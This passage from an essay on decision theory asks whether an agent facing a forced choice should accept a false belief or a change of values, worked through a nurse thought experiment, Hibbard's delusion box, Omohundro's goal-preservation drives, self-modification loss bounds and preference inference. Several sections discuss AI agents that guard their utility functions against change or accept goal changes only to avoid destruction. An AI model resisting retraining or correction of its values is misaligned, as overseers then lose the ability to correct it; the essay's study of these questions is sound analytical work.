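(3 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.875

If the agent turns on a delusion box, it can see anything it likes, but its guesses about the real variable become no better than a coin toss and its average falls to 0.5. So it leaves the box off. In the other example, the agent has to match a variable it can't observe directly by inferring it from two that it can. The variables follow a regular pattern, but at each step there is a 1% chance of a departure from it. The agent's earlier observations therefore gradually become less reliable, and it again does better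 by continuing to look.

The solution has limits, most of which Hibbard points out himself. Two examples support it, but they don't prove that it works in general. The designer has to describe what the agent should care about before the agent has learned its model of the world, for instance by assigning a utility of 1 when John Smith is healthy. The agent may later find nothing in its model that fits the description. In a world with no chance events, an agent that had learned all the rules would have no further reason to observe. A model can also be wrong without a delusion box. In a shorter piece, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard remarks that if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

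The nurse's values resemble those of Hibbard's agent. She wants her patients to recover, and she would not be satisfied with a register full of recoveries that she had made up. She needs accurate beliefs because she can serve these values only by finding out what is really happening to her patients. She should therefore object to the first drug even if it would make her feel better about her work.

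It does not follow that she should prefer the second drug. She wants accurate beliefs because someone who cares about her patients will act on them, and after the second drug no one in the clinic will care about her patients. Hibbard's own agents would refuse both drugs if they could. He proves that an agent that modifies itself only for a strict improvement will never choose to change its utility function, provided that its environment cannot read or alter its program. He also explains why beliefs need different treatment. An agent can judge a new utility function by predicting what would happen under it, but it would have to rely on its old way of predicting to judge a new one like this, so it has to test the new one against what it has already observed. Such an agent revises its beliefs in light of evidence and protects its values, which gives no support to trading the values away.

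The argument is stronger for agents that value knowledge for its own sake, since a false belief is a direct loss to them. But even these agents have a reason to keep their values, because if they stopped wanting knowledge, they would soon stop seeking it.

### Changes of value that an agent can accept

If accuracy matters only as a means, its defenders also have to show that accepting changed values can be worthwhile. Nate Soares (2014), in *Dark Arts of Rationality*, gives an example in which it plainly is. Omega, an imaginary being whose promises are completely reliable, makes an offer to an agent that has several final goals, one of which is A. Omega will bring A about, without using any of the agent's time or resources, if the agent replaces A with a new goal, B. B has no bearing on A or the agent's other goals, and the agent will achieve it with less time and fewer resources than A would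 have taken.

Suppose the agent has ten years. If it refuses the exchange, A will take six of them, leaving four for everything else it wants. If it accepts, A comes true without any work and B takes five years, leaving five. The agent should accept even though it doesn't yet care about B, because it still gets A and gains a year for its other present goals.

The example depends on A being a goal that an agent can finish. Soares stipulates that the agent wants its goals achieved and has no preferences about what happens afterwards. The nurse's goal is ongoing, because there will be new patients next month. If Omega cured everyone now in the clinic and then made her love commission, she would get only a small part of what she now values. She would have a much better reason to agree if Omega wiped out every disease she treats.

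An agent may also accept new values because it would otherwise lose the chance to act on any of its old ones. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, describes a system so poor that it accepts payment to add a marketer's products to its goals. A defeated military system might prefer changes that preserve some of its original goals to being destroyed, and a criminal one might agree to "rehabilitation", with respect for the law written into its utility function, to stay out of prison. A chess robot that can no longer pay for electricity will play no more games if it keeps its goals intact. If it also wants to sell running shoes, it might play 60 games in the time it once took to play 100, which is better than none by the standard of its love of chess. The same robot would resist attempts to make it like checkers as well, because it would play less chess and gain nothing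 in return.

Omohundro calls such situations rare and artificial, but they may be more common where agents have to deal with each other. Haggstrom (2020), introducing a paper written with James Miller and Roman Yampolskiy, argues that Omohundro and Bostrom's theory of AI goals needs careful scrutiny in that setting. For example, a hatred of giving in to blackmail could deter threats in the same way as a taste for revenge.

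These cases refute the rule that a rational agent never changes its final goals. They give weaker support to the claim that it should change its goals rather than its beliefs, because an agent could also accept a false belief in exchange for something it values. If Omega had offered A in exchange for believing something false about the moons of Jupiter, the agent should probably have agreed to that too.

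In Soares's other, more everyday example, a young woman wants to be a rock star for the fame, the money and the way of life, and in her world success depends entirely on the quality of the music. As long as music is only a means to fame, she practises the sitar by timetable, cuts corners and writes shallow songs. If she loved making music for its own sake, she would play in every spare hour and write much better songs. Soares argues that she should therefore come to love it that way, because people can't just decide to be as motivated by means as they are by ends.

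The change in the musician's goals is smaller than it looks. By "terminal goals", Soares means activities that feel like ends in themselves, not the considered final values in someone's utility function. The musician may still want fame as much as ever and have changed only how practising feels. If she really did come to value music for itself, that value could conflict with her desire for fame. She might turn down a catchy song because she thought it was bad, even though it would have made her famous, and her earlier self would regard that as a failure.

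### Soares's false beliefs and his retraction

Soares only partly supports the case for accurate beliefs, because the same post also recommends false ones. He describes keeping certain beliefs in mental compartments, which he entered when he needed to be more productive. One was that nothing was beyond his grasp. He generally thought this moderately likely, but inside the compartment he treated it as certain, which he found helped when a technical subject overwhelmed him. Another was that his willpower never ran out. He knew this was false, but the belief stopped him from using tiredness as an excuse before he was really tired. He also suggested telling oneself that drinking water improves alertness, since he held that placebos work even on people who know they are taking them.

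He wanted people to check these beliefs regularly against what they really thought, and he admitted that the method caused what he called cognitive dissonance even when it worked. His last technique was to make himself believe something completely at an intuitive level while rejecting it on reflection, without compartmentalizing the belief. He had done this only twice and warned that such a belief takes over whenever a person is tired or distracted.

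Soares now disclaims the post in a note at the top. He writes that his past self lacked the skill to keep the good parts of such techniques and discard the bad before he knew how to justify doing so. He adds that people can have all the benefits he described without compromising their beliefs. If he is right, he never needed the false beliefs to be productive and had not yet found the better method. That is a useful warning to anyone who thinks a particular false belief is indispensable. But like the original advice, it is one man's judgement of his own mind, and he measured nothing either time. The disclaimer covers the whole post, but his reason for it concerns beliefs and does not affect the reasoning about Omega's offer.

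### Whether moral knowledge could repair values

The asymmetry argument is much weaker if moral knowledge can change what an agent wants. Moral realists, who believe there are moral truths, could defend that possibility with two premises.

1. There are moral truths, and an agent that has accurate beliefs and reasons well can come to know them.
2. An agent that knows a moral truth is moved to act on it.

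If both are true, the second drug's effect might not last the full ten years. In the earlier illustration it did, and it prevented 1,200 recoveries. If the nurse had a one in twenty chance each month of reasoning her way back to her old concern, the effect would last about 20 months on average and prevent about 200 recoveries. With a one in five chance, it would prevent 50, as many as the false belief.

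Philosophers dispute the first premise, and even if it is true, an agent has to think to discover moral truths. A nurse who wants only to earn commission has no obvious reason to study ethics. She might still come across a moral argument by chance, or while trying to predict what her patients will do, since people act on their moral beliefs.

Followers of the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume object to the second premise. They hold that a belief moves someone to act only in combination with a desire. The walker who believes that it will rain takes an umbrella because she also minds getting wet. They argue that believing it is wrong to neglect a patient likewise moves only those who want to avoid doing wrong, and the second drug could remove that desire along with the nurse's concern for recovery. Some people do seem able to say accurately what is wrong and then do it without a qualm.

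A realist may answer that such people don't know that what they do is wrong, only that others call it wrong. This preserves the premise but creates a serious problem. If being moved is part of having moral knowledge, then the nurse who feels nothing for her patients lacks that knowledge, however much she knows about medicines, prices and everything else, and keeping her other beliefs accurate would not give it to her.

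The argument is also hard to reconcile with the nurse's choice as described. The second drug leaves her knowledge intact, and tonight she presumably knows that her patients' suffering matters. If such knowledge always motivates the person who has it, she will go on caring, and the drug cannot work. The realist could reply that moral knowledge motivates people only when they reflect on it, so the drug works at first and wears off as she reflects. But the first drug still looks no worse, because a mistake about which medicine works better leaves her moral knowledge intact, and therefore her concern for her patients too.

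The argument is more persuasive for an agent whose present values may be bad. A cruel man would fight any attempt to make him kind, but if he protects his values by accepting false beliefs, he may lose his only means of finding out that cruelty is wrong. An agent that thinks there may be moral truths, and that it may have missed some of them, has a reason to keep its beliefs accurate and let its values change with them. It need not be certain of either premise, but it must want to be good as well as wanting the things it now thinks are good. A paperclip maximiser doesn't want to be good, so it would see no reason to risk a change in its values.

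### Self-deception about what one cares about

The most damaging false beliefs may be the ones that people's own values produce. Jordan MacKenzie's *Self-Deception as a Moral Failure* discusses Florence Foster Jenkins, a New York socialite who believed she was an accomplished operatic soprano although she could not sing in tune. She played the piano well and could easily judge other people's performances. But she surrounded herself with flatterers and blamed her bad reviews on jealousy, and she eventually gave a concert at Carnegie Hall, where the audience roared with laughter.

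MacKenzie argues that people deceive themselves about what they value, such as their marriages and characters, and rarely about trivial things, because a truth is painful only to someone who cares about the opposite. Valuing something also commits a person to valuing it properly, which includes living by it and wanting to know how well one is doing. Self-deception prevents both. A student who wrongly believes that his work is going well sees no reason to study more, and someone who can't admit that a relationship is in trouble won't try to mend it. So anyone who values something is under rational pressure not to deceive herself about it. MacKenzie also argues that people owe it to themselves to take their own values seriously, which makes self-deception a moral failure even when, as with Jenkins, it does no great harm to others.

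An obvious counterexample is the new comedian who would never go on stage if she knew how likely she was to fail. MacKenzie answers that if her confidence makes the performance succeed, her belief may have been true and even justified, in which case she did not deceive herself. If the performance is terrible, her self-deception has made her an unfunny comedian, which is what she least wants to be. MacKenzie accepts that this may still have been worth it for her later career, but the comedian could reasonably wish she had found a way to see the truth and go on stage anyway. MacKenzie also accepts that a patient with terminal cancer may be better off believing she will recover. But the patient still loses something by her own standards, because she misses her last chance to engage with the people and projects that made her life worth living to her.

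The argument applies only partly to the nurse. The first drug would cause her false belief, so the belief would not begin as self-deception. It could become self-deception if she started explaining away her patients' deaths because she could not bear to have caused them, and the more she cared about her patients, the more tempted she would be to do this. Her good values would then help sustain the false belief, contrary to the asymmetry argument's assumption that good values help correct false beliefs.

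MacKenzie adds that if Jenkins had stopped valuing being a good singer, she would no longer have needed her false belief, and with enough evidence she might have lost it. That was close to a real choice between a changed value and a false belief, and many people would advise her to give up the ambition. She could still have played the piano, gone to concerts and paid for other people's. The advice is easy to give because her love of music, which was why she wanted to sing well, would have survived the change. The second drug would leave the nurse with no comparable value, because it removes the concern that motivates everything else she does in the clinic.

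## The case for comparing costs instead of fixing a priority

Some changes of value, such as giving up an ambition to sing, do little harm, while some false beliefs do a great deal. So an agent that must accept one or the other could compare the harm each would do and choose the less harmful, rather than always protecting its beliefs or always protecting its values.

### Measuring the two losses

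The nurse can measure the cost of each drug against what she would do if she took neither. She doesn't have that option, but she can still predict how it would turn out. If EU stands for expected utility and the intact agent is the agent as it is now, the two losses are:

Loss from the false belief = EU(intact agent's choices) − EU(choices under the false belief)

Loss from the changed values = EU(intact agent's choices) − EU(choices under the changed values)

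She calculates every term with the credences and utilities she has tonight, then accepts the smaller loss. The intact agent's expected utility appears in both formulas, so it doesn't affect which loss is smaller. But she needs it to work out how much she will lose in the predicament, and therefore how much she should be willing to give up to escape it.

An agent using this method judges a change of values by the values it already has, as Omohundro and Bostrom say it should, but it may end up accepting either the change or the false belief. It uses the considerations on both sides to estimate the harm each would do. The nurse can double her estimate of the harm from a false belief if she suspects that she is underestimating how far it will spread through her other decisions, or reduce it if she thinks she would eventually discover the mistake.

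A change of values can even benefit the agent. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), by Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, builds on Omohundro's example of an agent that deters others by changing its goals. It adds that the most useful change would probably depend on the agent's intelligence, and that many different AI systems might end up with similar components in their utility functions. An agent that foresaw such a benefit would welcome the change, so the change would not count as corruption.

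### The nurse's choice in numbers

Suppose the nurse expects to treat 100 patients for the infection. Medicine A cures 80% of them and medicine B cures 40%. Her utility is the number of cures. If she took neither drug, she would give everyone A and expect 80 cures. After taking the first drug, she gives everyone B and gets 40, so the false belief results in 40 fewer cures.

The number of cures she loses by taking the second drug depends on the supplier. If the commission always favours B, she again gives everyone B and loses 40 cures, so she has no reason to prefer either the first drug or the second. But suppose a rival supplier pays her more to prescribe A for half the patients. She then gives A to 50 patients and B to the other 50, which cures 40 + 20 = 60 of them. With changed values she now loses only 20 cures, so she should take the second drug.

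Other details can reverse the ranking again:

| The nurse's situation | Cures lost through the false belief | Cures lost through changed values | Drug she should take |
|---|---|---|---|
| The commission favours B for every patient | 40 | 40 | Either |
| The commission favours B for half the patients | 40 | 20 | The second |
| The same, but the false belief concerns only children, who are a quarter of the patients | 10 | 20 | The first |
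| The commission favours B for every patient, and the supplier also pays her to use the worse medicine for two other infections, with the same cure rates and 100 patients each | 40 | 120 | The first |
| She also writes the guideline that three colleagues follow, with 100 patients each, but earns commission only on her own prescriptions, always for B | 160 | 40 | The second |

In the last case, the nurse with the false belief sincerely recommends B to her colleagues. The nurse who wants commission gains nothing by misleading them, so she has no reason to change the guideline. In every case, moving a patient from A to B results in 0.4 fewer cures on average, so the better drug is the one that moves fewer patients.

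She may not know what the supplier will do. If she has a credence of 0.7 that the commission will favour B for everyone and 0.3 that it will favour B for only a quarter of the patients, the expected loss from changed values is

0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 10 = 31

This is less than 40, so she should take the second drug. She will regret it slightly less often than she might think, because even if the commission favours B for everyone, she will have lost no more than she would have with the first drug.

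The size of an error is a poor guide to the size of the loss. If a drug convinced the nurse that B cures 79% of patients, she would be wrong by 39 percentage points but lose no cures, because she would still think A slightly better. If it convinced her that B cures 81%, she would switch every patient and lose 40 cures. Changes of value have similar thresholds. Suppose a weaker version of the second drug left her caring about her patients but made her want commission too, so that a cure was worth 10 to her and the commission on each prescription of B was worth 3. She would still prescribe A.

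Prescribe A: 0.8 × 10 = 8

Prescribe B: 0.4 × 10 + 3 = 7

She would keep prescribing A, and her patients would lose nothing. If the commission were worth 5 to her, B would come to 9 and she would switch all of them to B. A rule of avoiding the larger distortion of her mind could therefore lead her to prescribe the more expensive drug.

All these figures assume that she never learns from how her patients fare. This assumption matters more for the cost of a false belief than for the cost of changed values.

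### How the losses grow over time

*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) extends Everitt and colleagues' model to agents with slightly wrong beliefs or slightly wrong utility functions, and calculates how much each kind of agent could lose. At every step the agent earns a utility between 0 and 1, so with a discount factor of γ it can earn at most 1/(1 − γ) in total.

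The errors have a maximum size, ε, at each step. An agent with a utility error scores each situation at most ε too high or too low. An agent with a belief error gives any event it might observe next a probability that is at most ε too high or too low. Both agents otherwise choose perfectly. In the worst case, by the correct beliefs and utilities, their losses are

Utility error: 2ε / (1 − γ)

Belief error: at most 2 / (1 − γ) − 2 / (1 − γ(1 − ε))

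The factor of 2 appears because an agent can go wrong about two plans at once. It may overrate the plan it chooses and underrate the best one by the same amount. With ε at 0.01, the formulas give these results:

| Discount factor γ | Most the agent could earn | Worst loss from a utility error | Bound on the loss from a belief error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 2 | about 99.5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.2 | about 1.65 |
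| 0.3 | about 1.43 | about 0.029 | about 0.012 |

For a patient agent, a small error in its beliefs can cause a far larger loss than a small error in its values. At γ = 0.99, a utility error would have to be almost 0.5 to cause the same worst-case loss as a belief error of 0.01.

An example from the proof by Tětek and colleagues, adapted here to the clinic, shows how a belief error does so much damage. A vaccine fridge has two settings. The first never fails. The second has a 2% chance of failing each day, and one failure spoils the vaccines for good. The nurse believes that both settings have a 1% chance of failing, so each estimate is off by only 0.01. Since the settings seem equally safe to her, she may choose the second every day. If she does, the chance that the vaccines are still usable is 98% after one day, about 82% after ten and about 13% after a hundred. If each day with usable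 vaccines is worth 1 and γ is 0.99, her expected total is about 34, compared with 100 if she always used the first setting.

The example for utility errors is an agent with two acts that are really worth 1 and 0.98. The agent scores both at 0.99, so it may always choose the worse one. If it does, it loses 0.02 each time, but its choices don't affect its later options, and the total loss is only 2.

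Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, independently derived the same formula for how far a belief error can distort an agent's estimate of a plan's value. They compare the futures the agent predicts with those that would really occur. The two overlap completely at first, and each step preserves at least 1 − ε of the remaining overlap, so at least (1 − ε)ᵗ is left after t steps. With ε at 0.01, up to 1% of the agent's prediction can be wrong after one step, about 10% after ten and about 63% after a hundred. An older formula added the full error again at every step, so the share of misplaced probability eventually exceeded 100%.

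Lobel and Parr also observe that such a false belief can act like a lower discount factor. An agent that wrongly thinks a good situation has a 1% chance of ending at each step values it as if γ were 0.9801 instead of 0.99, which roughly halves its apparent value, from 100 to about 50. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) likewise describes errors about rewards as less severe than errors about how the world works. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from Lobel and Parr's result that better analysis cannot remove the problem, so any improvement has to come from how the agent learns its model of the world.

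Belief errors compound only if earlier events affect later ones. The nurse's patients are more like the agent with two acts than like the fridge, because giving B to one patient does not usually make the next one sicker. If the patients are separate cases, a nurse with a belief error of ε can misjudge each by at most ε, and the worst loss is the same as for a utility error. The first drug would be more dangerous if overuse of B bred resistant bacteria, or if early failures drove patients away from the clinic.

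### When the order reverses, and what the bounds leave out

At γ = 0.3 the belief error has the smaller bound. Dividing the belief bound by the utility bound gives

γ / (1 − γ(1 − ε))

which is less than 1 whenever γ is below 1/(2 − ε), or about 0.503 when ε is 0.01. An agent that discounts this heavily cares mostly about the present step. If the present step's utility is already settled, a false prediction can do it no harm, whereas a wrong utility function misjudges it at once. The reversal is genuine in Lobel and Parr's setting, where the payoff depends on the present state and act.

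It disappears if the present utility also depends on what the agent is about to observe. The belief bound should then be 2ε / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ(1 − ε))), which is never below the utility bound. Tětek and colleagues include this dependence when they define an agent's value but leave it out of the proof, and they drop a factor of 1 − ε when they add up the losses. Correcting the proof matters little for patient agents, since at γ = 0.9 the belief bound rises from 1.65 to about 1.83. But an impatient agent should not assume, given the correction, that false beliefs lead to the smaller loss.

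The gap at γ = 0.99 may be smaller than the bounds suggest. Tětek and colleagues show that their belief bound is tight only up to a factor of 2, so the true worst loss could be below 99.5, though it is at least the 66 or so lost in the fridge example. They also consider random errors, and describe environments in which the expected loss is 0.5 out of 100 for an agent with a utility error and about 11 for one with a belief error, a factor of about 22 instead of 50.

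A more serious problem for the nurse is that the two errors have different units. An ε of 0.01 means one hundredth of the utility scale in one case and one percentage point of probability in the other. There is no reason to treat these as equal amounts of damage to a mind, or to assume that her two drugs cause errors of the same size. The second drug replaces everything she wants at work, so its utility error is certainly larger than 0.01. Once a utility error reaches 0.5, the formula allows the agent to lose everything it could have earned.

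The results also assume that the belief error never shrinks, so an agent that has observed the world for a thousand steps may still be wrong by as much as ε about the next one. This assumption fits a false belief that no evidence can shift, but it overstates the harm of one that the agent would correct. The results therefore give a patient agent good reason to fear small, lasting errors about a world in which mistakes accumulate, but they do not show how to rank the nurse's drugs.

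### Agents that choose imperfectly

An agent that compares costs also has to choose well. Tětek and colleagues studied agents whose beliefs and utilities are correct but whose choices fall slightly short of the best. At the start, such an agent's plan is worth at most ε less than the best plan available. If the agent can modify itself, its expected loss from step t onwards can grow to

min(ε / γᵗ⁻¹, 1 / (1 − γ))

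With ε at 0.01 and γ at 0.9, the loss is 0.01 at the first step, about 0.2 at step 30 and the full 10 by step 67. It grows exponentially because of discounting. At the first step, a disaster at step 67 counts for less than a thousandth of its eventual size, so a plan that includes it still looks almost perfect. In the proof's example, each version of the agent appoints the next, and they behave well for a long time until one starts making the worst choice at every step. With γ at 0.99, the loss would not reach its maximum until about step 918, so an agent that discounts the future more heavily can go wrong sooner.

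Agents that choose perfectly do not drift in this way, even if their beliefs or utilities are slightly wrong. They never appoint a successor that would do worse by their own standards, so their errors do not grow and the ability to modify themselves adds no further loss. An imperfect chooser that cannot modify itself also stays within ε of the best. The danger comes from combining imperfect choice with self-modification. This is a worst case, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every such agent will do so badly, but they find even a much slower decline worrying.

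The drift differs from the one in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, where each pill changes the values Gandhi uses to judge the next pill. The imperfect chooser can keep the right utility function throughout and still end up with a policy that serves it badly. An agent can therefore protect both its beliefs and its values and still lose what it cares about by carelessly changing how it chooses.

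Learning can suffer in the same way. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, consider an agent that changes itself whenever it can prove that the change raises its immediate utility. Suppose it predicts outcomes by fitting curves to past data and gains utility from a closer fit. It may keep adopting more flexible curves because each fits the data better than the last. If nothing limits this flexibility, the agent can eventually fit almost any pattern, including pure noise, and no fixed amount of data will guarantee that its predictions hold for new cases. Wang and colleagues propose that the agent accept a change only if the change clearly improves its predictions on separate data and keeps the curves' flexibility below a cap set by the amount of data available.

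These results give defenders of a fixed priority a reasonable argument. Someone who compares costs every time has many chances to make small mistakes, and may not notice them adding up. A rule such as "never accept a change of final goals" will sometimes give the worse answer, but it makes an agent harder to change through a series of small steps. Comparing costs is better for the nurse, who faces one choice with fairly clear numbers. An agent that expects thousands of offers, from people who may be trying to exploit it, has much more reason to adopt a rule.

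### Adding a price for inaccuracy

So far, a false belief has cost the nurse only the cures that she loses by acting on it. She may also want accurate beliefs for their own sake. Economists have recently proposed a way to count both. Massari and Newton (2026), in *Rational beliefs when the truth is not an option*, consider an agent that cannot believe the truth because none of the theories it takes seriously is true. They suggest that it choose a theory, together with an action that would be best if the theory were true, so as to maximise

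α × expected payoff + (1 − α) × accuracy

The weight α is a number from 0 to 1. Accuracy is the average logarithm of the probability the theory assigned to what happened, and the payoff is what the action actually yields, whatever the theory predicts.

*Learning and equilibrium in misspecified models* (2020), an earlier paper by Massari and Newton, illustrates the problem with a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. A gambler wins a dollar for each toss she predicts correctly, but she considers only two theories, that the chance of heads is 45% or that it is 90%. If she follows conditionalization, she will come to believe the first, which is slightly more accurate (its average log score is −0.74, against −0.76 for the second). She will then bet on tails and win 30 cents a toss on average. If she believed the second, she would bet on heads and win 70 cents, as much as someone who knew the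 truth. In slides from 2024 with the same title as the published paper, Massari and Newton calculate that the weighted mix favours the more profitable theory once α is above about 0.06.

Massari and Newton's proposal competes with Berk-Nash equilibrium, which Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo introduced in 2016. *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2026) sets out a general framework for agents that learn within an incorrect model. In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, the agent acts optimally given its beliefs, and its beliefs fit the results of its actions as well as its model allows. Massari and Newton object that an agent can meet both conditions and still have a lower payoff and less accurate beliefs than it could.

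They give the example of a monopolist who can charge 2 or 10. At the low price it really sells 34 units on average and takes in 68. At the high price it sells 2 units and takes in 20. But its theories of demand are all wrong. The one that best fits its sales at the low price predicts that it would sell 10 units at the high price and take in 100, so it raises the price. The sales it then sees persuade it to lower the price again. In the Berk-Nash equilibrium the monopolist settles on a theory that makes the two prices look equally good, and it keeps mixing them. If it held the same theory and always charged 2, it would earn more and its theory would fit the results better. (That theory is not the one it would have learned from charging 2 all the time, which is why the standard approach rules this out.)

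Massari and Newton argue that evolution favours their kind of agent, because people with more successful theories will multiply or find imitators. This argument supports the weight on payoff better than the weight on accuracy. When they let the number of people who hold a theory grow in proportion to its payoff, the population ends up with the theory that has the highest payoff, which corresponds to an α of 1. Accuracy affects the outcome in their model of imitation, but people in that model switch only to theories with both higher accuracy and a higher payoff, so nobody has to trade accuracy against payoff.

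The mix also takes the agent's payoffs as given, so it can rank false beliefs against each other but can't measure how bad a change of values would be. The nurse can still borrow the idea of counting inaccuracy as a loss in itself. When the commission favours B for everyone, she loses 40 cures whichever drug she takes. If she also minds being wrong about medicines as much as she would mind losing five cures, the first drug is as bad as losing 45, and she should take the second.

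It is harder to say where the nurse gets the figure of five. *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds* (2025) models belief change with a similar sum, in which people weigh how much they like a belief against how well it fits the evidence and how much effort it takes to change their minds. Its weights are meant to predict how people will respond to evidence, so they don't settle how much anyone ought to care about accuracy. *The Problem of Confirmation in the Everett Interpretation* (2015), which is about the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, doubts that one weighting could be right for every occasion, because if true beliefs always mattered as much as our practical goals, anyone who sat at home instead of running experiments would be irrational and not merely lazy. The nurse could let the weight vary with the subject, and care more about being right about medicines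 than about the moons of Jupiter. But she would still need a reason to value this particular belief at five cures instead of one or fifty, and the two losses cannot give her that reason.

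## The case that beliefs and values cannot be damaged separately

The nurse can compare the two losses only if a drug can damage her beliefs without damaging her values, or the reverse. People who reject the division between beliefs and values doubt that any drug can do this. Their most precise argument is that expected utility multiplies credences by utilities, so a change in one can cancel a change in the other.

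### Trading credences against utilities

Suppose another infection comes in two strains, and the nurse has to treat each patient before she knows which strain it is. Tablets cure only the first strain and syrup cures only the second. She has a credence of 0.5 in each. The first strain is more painful, so curing it is worth 4 to her and curing the second is worth 2. The wrong medicine is worth 0.

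Tablets: 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2

Syrup: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1

Now suppose a nurse has credences of 0.2 and 0.8, and values curing the first strain at 10 and curing the second at 1.25.

Tablets: 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 2

Syrup: 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 1.25 = 1

She disagrees with the original nurse about the facts and about what matters, but the two disagreements cancel out exactly. There is a general recipe for this. If p is the old credence in a state of the world and q is the new one, multiply the utility of everything that could happen in that state by p/q. The product that enters the calculation then stays the same:

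q × (p/q) × u = p × u

Here the multipliers are 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. Decision theorists call such utilities state-dependent because an outcome's worth depends on the state of the world in which it happens.

The recipe can also relabel damage. If the original nurse takes an unmarked drug and starts prescribing syrup, each of the last two rows of this table explains why.

| | Credences in the two strains | Worth of curing each strain | Tablets | Syrup |
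|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original nurse | 0.5 and 0.5 | 4 and 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Both changed, with no effect | 0.2 and 0.8 | 10 and 1.25 | 2 | 1 |
| False belief only | 0.2 and 0.8 | 4 and 2 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Changed values only | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.6 and 3.2 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

Baccelli (2019) explains in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* why a 1954 theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage does not rule this out. Savage proved that if an agent's choices obey certain axioms, only one set of credences fits them, provided the agent's utilities do not vary with the state. But we cannot tell from the choices whether they do. The rescaled versions obey all the same axioms, so any credences that give every state some probability will fit the choices.

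Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane illustrated the problem in 1990 with two currencies. In a version of their example adapted here from Baccelli, the exchange rate depends on an election. A franc will buy one crown if the Reds win and half a crown if the Blues win. A woman is indifferent between winning a franc if the Reds win and winning a franc if the Blues win. An observer who assumed that a franc was worth the same to her whoever won would conclude that her credence in each party winning was 0.5. But a crown will be worth twice as many francs if the Blues win, so she is also indifferent between winning two crowns if the Reds win and winning one crown if the Blues win. A second observer, who offered her bets only in crowns and assumed that a crown was worth the same to her whoever won, would conclude that her credence in the Reds winning was 1/3. The observers disagree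 about her beliefs, which have not changed, because each treats a different currency as having a fixed value.

### Jeffrey's decision theory

A similar freedom appears in Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, axiomatized by Ethan Bolker. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, contrasts it with Savage's theory. Savage's agent has to rank gambles that could never take place, such as one in which a coin toss decides tomorrow's weather. Jeffrey's agent ranks only propositions, such as that she goes for a swim with friends, and keeps her actual beliefs about how the world works. The utility of the swim is an average over the ways it might go, with cramp or without, weighted by how likely each is if she swims. The utility of swimming with cramp is in turn an average over drowning and not drowning, and so on without end. In this theory, no outcome's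 utility is independent of the agent's credences.

Bolker proved how far credences and utilities can change together without altering the agent's ranking. If a proposition that is certain to be true has a utility of 0, the rule is

new credence = old credence × (1 + c × old utility)

new utility = old utility / (1 + c × old utility)

where c is any number that keeps the expression in brackets above zero for every proposition. Suppose the nurse has a credence of 0.5 that most of her patients will recover this winter, which is worth 1 to her, and a credence of 0.5 that most will not, which is worth −1. With c at 0.5, she has a credence of 0.75 in a good winter worth about 0.67, and a credence of 0.25 in a bad winter worth −2. One observer could call her undecided and another could call her an optimist who dreads a bad winter, and they would predict the same preferences.

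This freedom is narrower than in the two-strain example, because it depends on a single number, c, and a proposition with a utility of 0 keeps its credence. It disappears if the agent's utilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit, since only c = 0 then satisfies the condition. A LessWrong discussion, *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, mentions another way to determine the credences, by treating the agent's judgements about which of two things is more probable as data in their own right.

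### Agents that may be choosing badly

Real people's behaviour is even harder to interpret than that of Savage's and Jeffrey's agents because, unlike those agents, people often choose badly by their own credences and utilities. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) imagine an observer who knows what a person would do in every situation. The observer tries to split this behaviour into a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions and includes all the person's biases and mistakes.

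Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function can fit an agent's behavior, given a suitable planner. A nurse who always prescribes the better medicine may want her patients to recover and be good at planning. She may instead want them to stay ill, but be so bad at planning that she always does the opposite of what would serve that goal. Or she may want nothing and prescribe by reflex. Watching her in more clinics would not show which account is correct, because all three predict everything she does.

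When several explanations fit the evidence equally well, scientists usually choose the simplest, but the paper's main result is that this fails too. Simplicity here means the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. The account in which the nurse wants nothing is among the simplest, because the program needs little beyond a description of what she does. Adding two minus signs to a sensible account, one to what she wants and one to how she plans, turns it into its opposite, so the two are about equally simple.

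Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a sensible account must be long. It would have to specify, for example, how strongly irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay, and why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. This argument is a conjecture, and all their claims about simplicity assume a reasonable programming language, which nobody has managed to define. But the problem of opposites would remain even if sensible accounts were short.

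People nevertheless judge what others want and when they are making mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share normative assumptions, their term for assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They also infer that people cannot have learned these from observation alone.

All these results concern what an observer can infer from choices. They would show that the nurse's beliefs and values are not really separate only if a belief were nothing more than the choices it leads to, which is a much stronger claim. Baccelli points out that even economists who want to match every belief to a pattern of choices need not think the belief is only that pattern. The nurse is also better placed than the observer, because she knows what each drug does before she takes it.

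### Wanting things that do not exist

Another argument against separating beliefs from values is that an agent can only value things it can represent. The nurse can want her patients to recover only if her model of the world includes patients and recovery. If that model changes enough, her values may have to change too.

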